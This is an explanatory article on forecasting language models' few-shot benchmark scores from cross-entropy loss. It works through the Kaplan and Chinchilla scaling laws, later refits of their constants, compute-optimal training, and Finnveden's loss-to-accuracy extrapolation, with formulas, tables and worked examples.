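# Forecasting the few-shot benchmark scores of language models from cross-entropy loss

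## What are cross-entropy loss, few-shot accuracy and a scaling law?

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Training a large one costs so much that a developer usually gets one attempt, so researchers train small models first and extrapolate. A model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, extrapolates smoothly, but most people want to know how the model will score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. To forecast that score, researchers project the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet using a formula called a scaling law, then convert the loss into a score using a curve fitted to the scores of existing models.

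### Tokens, parameters and compute

Text enters a model as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts all of them to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the training text. The result is a base model. Developers then usually add post-training, which makes the model follow instructions or reason at length. The classic scaling laws describe only base models.

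Training compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which gives the first 2. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which gives the other 4. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the shortcut with a detailed count for six models, and the two differed by at most about 10%. The paper's model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

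### Cross-entropy loss

Take a text of $T$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that really came at position $t$, having seen everything before it. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

A lower loss is better, and it is measured in nats because the calculation uses the natural logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model assigns a probability of 5% to "really" after "I", then 50% to "like" and 10% to "chocolate" (invented numbers). The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 2.0 nats.

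People often convert the loss into perplexity, which is $e^L$. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. The typical probability on the right token is $e^{-2.0}$, or 13.5%, where "typical" means the geometric mean. The ordinary average of the three probabilities above is higher, at nearly 22%, because the logarithm gives more weight to low probabilities such as the 5%. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in the 50,257-token vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats, while large models of the early 2020s had losses somewhere near 2. Even a fall of 0.1 nats multiplies the typical probability on the right token by about 1.1.

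Validation loss is the same quantity measured on text that the developer kept out of training, so that memorised passages do not lower it. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss instead. They argued that this is equivalent to validation loss as long as the model does not train on the same text twice, since each batch is new to the model when its loss is recorded. Two losses are comparable only if they are computed on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

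The measure is old but still in use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should adopt it as a common yardstick.

### Few-shot accuracy

Before 2020 the usual way to get a good benchmark score out of a language model was to retrain it on thousands of labelled examples of the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, skipped the retraining. They put solved examples into the prompt of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, followed them with one unsolved case, and left the parameters alone. The number of examples was usually between 10 and 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model could take in at once. One-shot testing allows a single example, and zero-shot testing only an instruction. A solved line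 from one of their prompts runs:

> Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob

The last line of such a prompt ends at the arrow, and the model's answer is what it writes next. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the final word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% in this format, compared with 76.2% with no examples. The same format lowered the score of the smallest model in the family by almost 20%. So few-shot accuracy depends on both skill at the task and the ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt, and a forecaster cannot easily separate the two.

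Multiple-choice tests can be scored without having the model write an answer. Brown and colleagues computed the probability that the model gave to each option as a continuation of the prompt, usually averaging per token so that long answers were not penalized. They then counted the most probable option as the model's choice. The score therefore depends on the same kind of probabilities as the loss, but it reflects only which option ranked highest.

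Raw percentages are awkward to compare across tests, because guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test and next to nothing where the model must supply the answer itself. Normalised accuracy removes the guessing:

$$a_{\text{norm}} = \frac{a - a_{\text{guess}}}{a_{\text{max}} - a_{\text{guess}}}$$

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on a four-choice test becomes $(0.70 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.60$. Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early forecast from loss, rescales the GPT-3 results this way. Its floor is the score from either answering at random or always giving the most common answer. The correction can be large. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 at 43.9% on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which becomes about 0.25, or a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

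### The two scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from parameters, training tokens or compute. Most are built from power laws, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same other factor, so that the plot is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters:

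$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters without the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers), and $D$ is the size of the dataset in tokens. The exponents, $\alpha_N = 0.076$ and $\alpha_D = 0.103$, set how fast the loss falls as each grows. With unlimited data the formula becomes $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, and doubling the model lowers the loss by about 5%. The constants $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$ set the scale, so that a model with $N_c$ parameters and unlimited data would have a loss of 1 nat. Kaplan and colleagues gave these constants no deeper meaning, since they change with the vocabulary.

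This formula goes to zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, and no real model can get there. After "I really like" many words are reasonable, and no predictor could be sure of the right one. Kaplan and colleagues knew this but saw no sign that their models were getting near the limit. Hoffmann and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind's predecessor DeepMind with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, put the limit into the formula:

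$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which they identified with the "entropy of natural text". The second term is the penalty for using only $N$ parameters, this time including embeddings. The third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. These two penalties make up the reducible loss. The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained to test it.

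Since $C \approx 6ND$, a developer with a fixed budget can buy a larger model only by giving it less text. The compute-optimal split is the one that reaches the lowest loss for the money. To find it, substitute $D = C/6N$ into the Chinchilla law and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the optimum, a slightly larger model or slightly more text would lower the loss by the same amount. A model trained on fewer tokens than the optimum is undertrained for its size, and one trained on more is overtrained. Overtraining can still be sensible, because a small model takes less compute to run once trained.

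The two teams disagreed about the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2, which led to their rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had meanwhile followed the earlier advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token for each. Chinchilla used about the same compute on a model a quarter of the size and scored higher on most tests. The table applies the Chinchilla law to both models, using constants that Epoch AI, a research group, refitted in 2024 (terms may not add up exactly because of rounding).

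| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, nats | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU accuracy, five examples | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| MMLU, normalised | 0.47 | 0.57 |

### What later work revised

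The exact numbers in both laws are now outdated. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement between the laws to embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model. When they simulated the Kaplan study from the Chinchilla law, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count and using only small models, the optimal model size grew as $C^{0.74}$ to $C^{0.78}$, close to the $C^{0.73}$ Kaplan and colleagues reported. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, also attributed the disagreement to details of the training schedule and tuning.

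The Chinchilla constants had a fault of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the Epoch AI refit, recovered 240 data points from a published figure and noticed that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 that DeepMind had actually used. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 did further damage. Their replacement is

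$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

which brings the ratio back to about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found the original parameter counts ambiguous by up to 15% and got a ratio near 20 whichever count they used. The rule of thumb looks sturdier than the constants behind it. The irreducible loss is a weak spot, because nobody measures it directly; it is whatever the fit leaves over at infinite size and data. The refit moved it from 1.69 to 1.82, and that alone is most of the reason why Chinchilla's reducible loss drops from about 0.23 nats to 0.16.

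The formula itself is still open to revision. The Chinchilla law adds separate penalties for model size and data, so the two don't interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, let them interact by raising the sum of the penalties to a fitted power. On their own set of training runs, the Chinchilla form missed by 0.8% on average within the range of the fit and by 5.2% on much larger models, where the new form missed by 0.7%. On a second, public set of runs, the two forms were nearly equal on much larger models, with errors of 2.5% for Chinchilla and 2.3% for the new form. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attributed much of the trouble with scaling laws to careless tuning. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they needed to try 256 training configurations to get an accurate law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling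 laws as empirical fits that hold over a limited range.

### The forecasting problem

An error of a few percent in predicted loss can be larger than the difference between two models with quite different benchmark scores. In the table, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by 0.026 nats, a little over 1%, but Chinchilla scores 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The comparison is not clean, since DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the tokeniser and the mix of training text. Still, neither law gives a reason to expect a 7.6-point gap, or to expect Chinchilla to do worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics.

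Both laws predict loss, but people want to know about abilities. Brown and colleagues considered whether a falling loss might reflect only better modelling of quirks in the training text, and they reported that lower loss did go with better scores across a broad range of tasks. That finding doesn't specify how much scores improve for a given drop in loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that scores cannot come straight from the scaling laws, because the benchmarks differ from the task on which the models trained. A forecaster has to estimate the relationship between loss and accuracy from the scores of existing models.

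## Why can benchmark scores not be extrapolated from model size?

The obvious way to forecast a larger model's score is to plot existing scores against the number of parameters and extend the line. Brown and colleagues published such a plot in 2020, showing accuracy on 42 benchmarks, and the average over all 42, for eight models ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The average climbs steadily with size, and faster when the prompt contains solved examples. Brown and colleagues warned that the average was not a rigorous benchmark, but it is still tempting to extend the line to a model with a trillion parameters.

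All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1.7 for GPT-3. Keeping the amount of text constant is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, and Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether loss and scores would keep improving smoothly as models grew. But a forecaster usually wants to know the best score achievable with a given amount of compute, and a developer with more compute can increase both the amount of text and the number of parameters.

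Finnveden argues in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that the small models were trained on far more text than was efficient for their size, which makes them look too good compared with the largest one. A straight line fitted through the eight points therefore starts too high and rises too slowly. Extending it to a larger model underestimates what that model could do with a suitable amount of text.

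### Did GPT-3 have enough text?

That depends on the scaling law. To find the cheapest route to a given loss under the Kaplan law, hold $L$ fixed and minimise the product $ND$, which is proportional to compute. The minimum lies at

$$D = \frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_N}\, D_c \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}$$

so the efficient amount of text grows as $N^{0.74}$. With the constants from Kaplan and colleagues, a model with 175 billion parameters needs about 313 billion tokens, almost exactly what GPT-3 had. The smallest model needs about 1.5 billion and had 200 times that. By this law the small models were heavily overtrained and the largest was about right, which is how Finnveden described them in 2020.

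The Chinchilla law came out two years later and changed the labels. Hoffmann and colleagues gave two figures for the optimal amount of training text for a 175-billion-parameter model, 3.7 trillion tokens and over 4.2 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on less than a tenth of either. The table compares the two laws for four of the eight models. The Chinchilla columns use the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. The losses are in nats and apply to DeepMind's text and tokens, so they are not GPT-3's measured losses.

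| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Efficient text, Kaplan law | Efficient text, Chinchilla law | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with efficient text (Chinchilla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2,400 | 1.5 billion | 3.1 billion | 2.69 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 231 | 8.4 billion | 29 billion | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| 13 billion | 23 | 46 billion | 260 billion | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 175 billion | 1.7 | 313 billion | 3.1 trillion | 2.01 | 1.93 |

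By the Chinchilla law, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about the right amount of text, the smaller models were overtrained, and GPT-3 was badly undertrained. The results at the left end of the plot are therefore too good, and those at the right end are too poor. By the Kaplan law, only the results at the left end are too good. In both cases the line through the points is too flat, because the efficient amount of text rises with model size and the amount actually used did not.

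The Chinchilla law also shows how large the error is. With the amount of training text fixed, a larger model reduces only the penalty for limited model size. Along the compute-optimal path, the penalty for limited data shrinks too, and it always equals $\alpha/\beta$ times the size penalty. The loss therefore falls $1 + \alpha/\beta$ times as fast, or 1.95 times with the refitted constants. Between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, it falls by 0.68 nats with the text fixed and by 1.32 nats with compute-optimal amounts of text. A plot of scores against model size is distorted in the same way to the extent that scores follow loss.

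Kaplan and colleagues also had a formula for the most efficient training run when the developer stops well before the model has learned all it can from the text. By this formula, a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on only about 120 billion tokens. Even GPT-3 was therefore overtrained by a factor of about 2.4, but the smallest model was overtrained by a factor of about 36, so the imbalance between small and large models remains.

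### A model ten times as large

Suppose a developer in 2020 had ten times GPT-3's compute. The published Chinchilla constants give GPT-3 a reducible loss of

$$\frac{406.4}{(1.75\times10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31$$

About four fifths of the reducible loss comes from limited data. If the developer uses all the new compute to train a larger model, with 1.75 trillion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, the size penalty drops to 0.03, but the data penalty stays at 0.25, so the reducible loss is 0.28. Even an infinitely large model trained on those tokens could not reduce it below 0.25.

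With the compute-optimal split, the model has 69 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3, and is trained on 7.6 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.10, for a reducible loss of 0.19. Growing the model alone lowers the loss by 0.03 nats, while the best use of the same compute lowers it by 0.13. A forecaster who extrapolated from size would be forecasting the score of the model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which uses the compute poorly.

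With the refitted constants, GPT-3's reducible loss is 0.19, the model ten times as large reaches 0.16, and the best split reaches 0.12. The best split now has 173 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, so the developer should keep GPT-3 at almost the same size and train it on ten times as much text.

The next table shows the total loss each law predicts. Losses are comparable only within a column, because Kaplan and colleagues measured theirs on different text. The values in all three columns are also extrapolated well beyond the models used to fit the laws.

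| | Kaplan law | Chinchilla law, published | Chinchilla law, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Ten times the parameters, same text | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Same compute, best split | 1.50 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| Parameters in the best split | 640 billion | 69 billion | 173 billion |
| Tokens in the best split | 0.8 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| Share of the possible gain that size alone achieves | 64% | 26% | 43% |

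The two Chinchilla fits give nearly the same total loss for GPT-3 but differ on how much of it is reducible. Undoing the rounding of the data exponent lowers GPT-3's data penalty only from 0.25 to 0.22. Most of the remaining drop, to 0.13, comes from correcting the fitting program's early stop, which happened because the program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. One symptom of this problem was the original paper's narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates optimal model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had somewhat more than 400.

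The refit is more reliable, since it also agrees with the other two methods in the DeepMind paper, but it is still imprecise. The constant $B$, which scales the data penalty, is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The comparison between the rows therefore deserves more weight than any single number. Both fits give a gain of 0.03 nats from size alone and at least twice that from the best split.

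### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on so little text because they followed the Kaplan analysis, which they noted led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. The dispute is over the exponent $a$ in the rule that the optimal model size grows as $C^a$, where $C$ is training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found $a = 0.73$, and Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5.

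Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' wrong exponent partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay). Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were worse than a shorter, complete run would have given. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less text look less effective than it was.

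*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* tested that explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Porian and colleagues first imitated the Kaplan set-up, then corrected one thing at a time. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the exponent moved as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the Kaplan set-up | 0.84 |
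| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for the batch size, the number of tokens in each update.)

The last layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by roughly 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. Training them past the warmup made small models seem to need more text than they did. The fixed batch size of about half a million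 tokens also left efficiently trained small models with only a few hundred updates. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without it.

Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to the uncounted embeddings, which grow more slowly than the rest of a model. In the Chinchilla family, embeddings make up half the parameters of a model with about 20 million, but a negligible share of a very large one. Leaving them out bends the relation between compute and optimal size at small scale, so a straight line fitted there is too steep. Pearce and Song trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and analysed the same runs both ways. The exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

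In October 2026 Lourie and colleagues, who attribute most of the trouble to poor tuning, tried six ways of counting parameters on carefully tuned models, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. This conflicts less with Pearce and Song than it seems to, because Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted the loss of larger models, whereas Pearce and Song looked at the recommended split between model size and training text. Porian and colleagues made their corrections one at a time, and their results are consistent with both parameter counting and poor tuning as causes. Counting the last layer accounts for a little over a third of the change in the recommended split, and warmup and tuning account for most of the rest. In each explanation the errors come from small models, and correcting them supports increasing model size and training text about equally.

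### Size as an axis for later models

For a while after GPT-3, a forecast from size would have suited the models developers built, because they added parameters while keeping the training text near 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and trained on 270 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, it scored 80.2% without examples, against 78.9% for GPT-3 and 79.2% for Gopher. Chinchilla later scored 80.8% with only 70 billion parameters.

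Any line fitted to the three older models that rises with model size would have predicted the lowest score for Chinchilla, the smallest of the four. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts losses of 2.01 for GPT-3, 2.00 for Gopher, just under 2.00 for Megatron-Turing NLG and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and their HellaSwag scores rise in the same order. Some other benchmarks don't follow this order exactly. Gopher scored below GPT-3 on LAMBADA, and Chinchilla tied with Gopher on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. But on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

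Developers have since moved to the opposite extreme and overtrain small models on purpose, to make them cheaper to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, studied this practice with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute and the ratio $M = D/N$, assuming that the exponents for size and data are equal:

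$$L(C, M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right) C^{-\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is half the shared exponent, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes, models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters lie on a straight line of reducible loss against compute. A different ratio gives a parallel line at a different height. Size can therefore serve as an axis if all the models, including the one to be forecast, share the same ratio and training recipe. If the ratio varies, the points lie on different lines, and the slope between them is of little use for forecasting.

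Training a small model on more tokens can close most of the gap in loss between it and a much larger one. That study included a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion, or 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the smaller model would have been trained on only 28 billion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that training it on 900 billion instead lowers its loss by 0.23 nats, about four fifths of the gap between the two models when both are trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

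Published token counts are similarly uneven relative to model size. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table, last updated in February 2026, of models with downloadable parameters, lists two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 2024, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Both trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, or about 690 per parameter for the smaller model and 340 for the larger. The GPT-3 models also all trained on the same number of tokens, though a much smaller one. The ratio varies between developers too. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* gives 96 for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B, which were released a week apart in June 2024.

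A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, because it uses only part of its parameters for each token. DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks, has 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active at a time. It was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which is 91 tokens per total parameter or 333 per active parameter. Its place on a plot against size depends on which count the forecaster uses. Finnveden avoided this problem by plotting scores against loss, since a model's loss reflects both its parameters and its training text.

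## How is a forecast made from loss, step by step?

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fits a curve from loss to accuracy using the eight GPT-3 models, then uses the Kaplan scaling law to estimate the cost of reaching a lower loss. As an algorithm, the procedure is:

1. Read each model's validation loss off a chart that Brown and colleagues published.
2. Collect the models' few-shot scores and sort the benchmarks into 11 categories.
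3. Normalise the scores, average them within each category, then average the categories.
4. Fit a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to normalised accuracy against the logarithm of the loss.
5. Pick a target accuracy and read off the loss it requires.
6. Use the Kaplan law to find the cheapest combination of parameters and training tokens that reaches that loss.
7. Compute $6ND$ to get the number of operations, and divide by $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per dollar, a 2020 price.

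A forecaster who has a budget and wants to know the score does steps 5 to 7 in reverse.

### From scores to a curve

Brown and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into nine groups. Finnveden uses eleven categories, with separate ones for arithmetic, unscrambling words and SAT analogies (questions from an American college entrance exam). The others include translation, factual questions, reading comprehension and choosing the right ending for a passage.

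Arithmetic has 10 benchmarks, while the average category has about 4.5, and GPT-3's arithmetic scores rise steeply at the largest model sizes. A plain average over benchmarks therefore seems to accelerate sharply at the end. Weighting each category equally makes the acceleration much milder, but it also gives SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests, no more weight than the SAT analogies, a single unusual test. Finnveden thought equal weights were the better choice but "hardly ideal".

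Normalising a score requires a maximum as well as a minimum, and the maximums are rough estimates. Where Brown and colleagues reported human performance, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, Finnveden guessed a maximum of 55. These guesses affect any forecast of "near-optimal" scores. A BLEU score of 40 is 73% of the maximum if the maximum is 55, but 62% if it is 65.

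The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the loss because the loss is related to parameters, data and compute by power laws. If $L$ is proportional to $C^{-k}$, then

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - k \ln C$$

so equal steps along the axis are equal multiples of compute. A straight line on this plot means that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time compute grows tenfold. Finnveden found it natural to fit scores against the logarithm of compute, and using log loss comes to the same thing without the distortion from how the GPT-3 models divided their compute between size and text.

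With $a$ for normalised accuracy, the two fitted curves are

$$a = p - q\ln L \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{a}{1-a} = r - s\ln L$$

where $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are constants found by the fit. The line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. The sigmoid never does. Near the top, its remaining error, $1-a$, shrinks as a power of the loss. Finnveden expected most benchmarks to follow some kind of S-curve, with a slow start, faster improvement, and a gradual approach to the ceiling. But noisy points from the lower part of an S-curve say little about where it will bend. Finnveden's sigmoid settles this by assumption, since it always runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at 0.5.

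Finnveden treated the sigmoid as the median guess but thought it more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores so far looked quite straight. The line would probably reach scores above 90% too early. Scores in three categories clearly did not follow a line: arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a reasoning test whose writers searched for questions that fooled language models. Finnveden did not extend a line for any of the three, or a sigmoid for ANLI, where GPT-3 had barely begun to beat guessing, but all three still count in the overall average.

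### The cheapest way to reach a given loss

Step 6 is a small optimisation problem. In the Kaplan law, write $x = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}$ for the term that depends on size and $y = D_c/D$ for the term that depends on data. Then $L = (x+y)^{\alpha_D}$, so fixing the loss fixes the sum:

$$x + y = L^{1/\alpha_D}$$

Compute is proportional to $ND$, which is smallest when $x^{\alpha_D/\alpha_N}\,y$ is largest. Setting the derivative to zero along the line $x+y = \text{constant}$ gives $x/y = \alpha_D/\alpha_N$, which is where the earlier formula for the efficient amount of text comes from. Substituting this back gives the parameters and tokens for any target loss:

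$$N(L) = N_c\left(1+\frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_D}\right)^{\alpha_D/\alpha_N} L^{-1/\alpha_N} \approx \frac{1.35\times10^{14}}{L^{13.2}}$$

$$D(L) = D_c\left(1+\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_N}\right) L^{-1/\alpha_D} \approx \frac{4.24\times10^{13}}{L^{9.71}}$$

If the model goes through the text once, the compute is

$$C(L) = 6\,N(L)\,D(L) \approx \frac{3.4\times10^{28}}{L^{22.9}}$$

The exponent is the sum of the other two, $1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_D$. By this formula, ten times the compute is enough to train a model 3.8 times as large on 2.7 times as much text, which lowers the loss by just under 10%.

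With an exponent of 22.9, a 1% error in the required loss changes the required compute by about 26%. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) compares the GPT-3 models' training curves with the Kaplan law and estimates that the different training text and longer context cause an error of up to about 2% of the loss. The 2020 forecast mixes the same two sources, and a 2% error in loss changes the compute by a factor of about 1.6. The choice of constants matters more. Kaplan and colleagues published a second set, from separate fits to size and data, and Finnveden found that using it made the final compute estimates 2 to 5 times as large.

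With the same exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3%, which changes most scores by a few points at most. So a forecast of the score for a given budget is much more reliable than a forecast of the budget needed to reach a given score.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has invented normalised accuracies of 0.30 at a loss of 2.4 and 0.45 at a loss of 2.0. These two points are just enough to determine either curve, with $q = 0.82$ for the line and $s = 3.55$ for the sigmoid. The remaining columns use the formulas above and the 2020 compute figure.

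| Loss, nats | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, sigmoid | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.3 billion | 8.6 billion | $7.0\times10^{19}$ | 290 |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 15 billion | 51 billion | $4.5\times10^{21}$ | 19,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 650 billion | 830 billion | $3.2\times10^{24}$ | 13 million |
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 7.2 trillion | 4.9 trillion | $2.1\times10^{26}$ | 870 million |
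| 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 135 trillion | 42 trillion | $3.4\times10^{28}$ | 140 billion |

The curves agree at a loss of 1.5, so the choice between them hardly matters there. At a loss of 1.0, the line predicts a normalised accuracy above 100% and the sigmoid predicts about 90%. The disagreement looks larger when measured by the compute needed to reach 90%. The line reaches 90% at a loss of 1.16 and the sigmoid at 1.02. By the formula relating loss to compute, reaching 1.02 takes 19 times as much compute as reaching 1.16.

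Going from a loss of 2.0 to 1.5 takes about 700 times the compute, from a model 44 times as large and 16 times as much text. But Kaplan and colleagues also published a separate law for compute alone:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Under this law, the required compute grows as $L^{-20}$, so the same improvement takes only about 300 times as much compute. The gap between the two estimates widens as the loss falls, and eventually the laws contradict each other.

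### The contradiction between Kaplan's two laws

The compute law applies when developers train large models and stop early. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of compute was to stop when the loss was still about 10% above what the model would reach with unlimited training. Under this approach, training text grows only as $C^{0.26}$, where $C$ is compute.

The law in $N$ and $D$ was fitted to models trained until their test loss stopped improving. It gives the minimum loss that any model can reach with a fixed amount of text, however large the model is and however many times it trains on the text. If the amount of text grows only as $C^{0.26}$, this minimum falls roughly as $C^{-0.03}$. The compute law predicts that loss falls faster, as $C^{-0.050}$, so with enough compute it predicts a loss below the minimum.

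Kaplan and colleagues put the meeting point at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten either way. Finnveden, who compared the compute law with $C(L)$, also put it near a trillion parameters. But the location depends heavily on the constants. Setting the compute law equal to $C(L)$ puts the meeting point at about 0.6 trillion parameters with the constants from the separate fits, and at over 40 trillion with the constants used above. Ratios such as the 700 and the 300 depend only on the exponents, so they vary less than any absolute number of operations.

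Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the crossing might be where language models run out of things to learn from text. In that case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, and loss would stop falling there or earlier.

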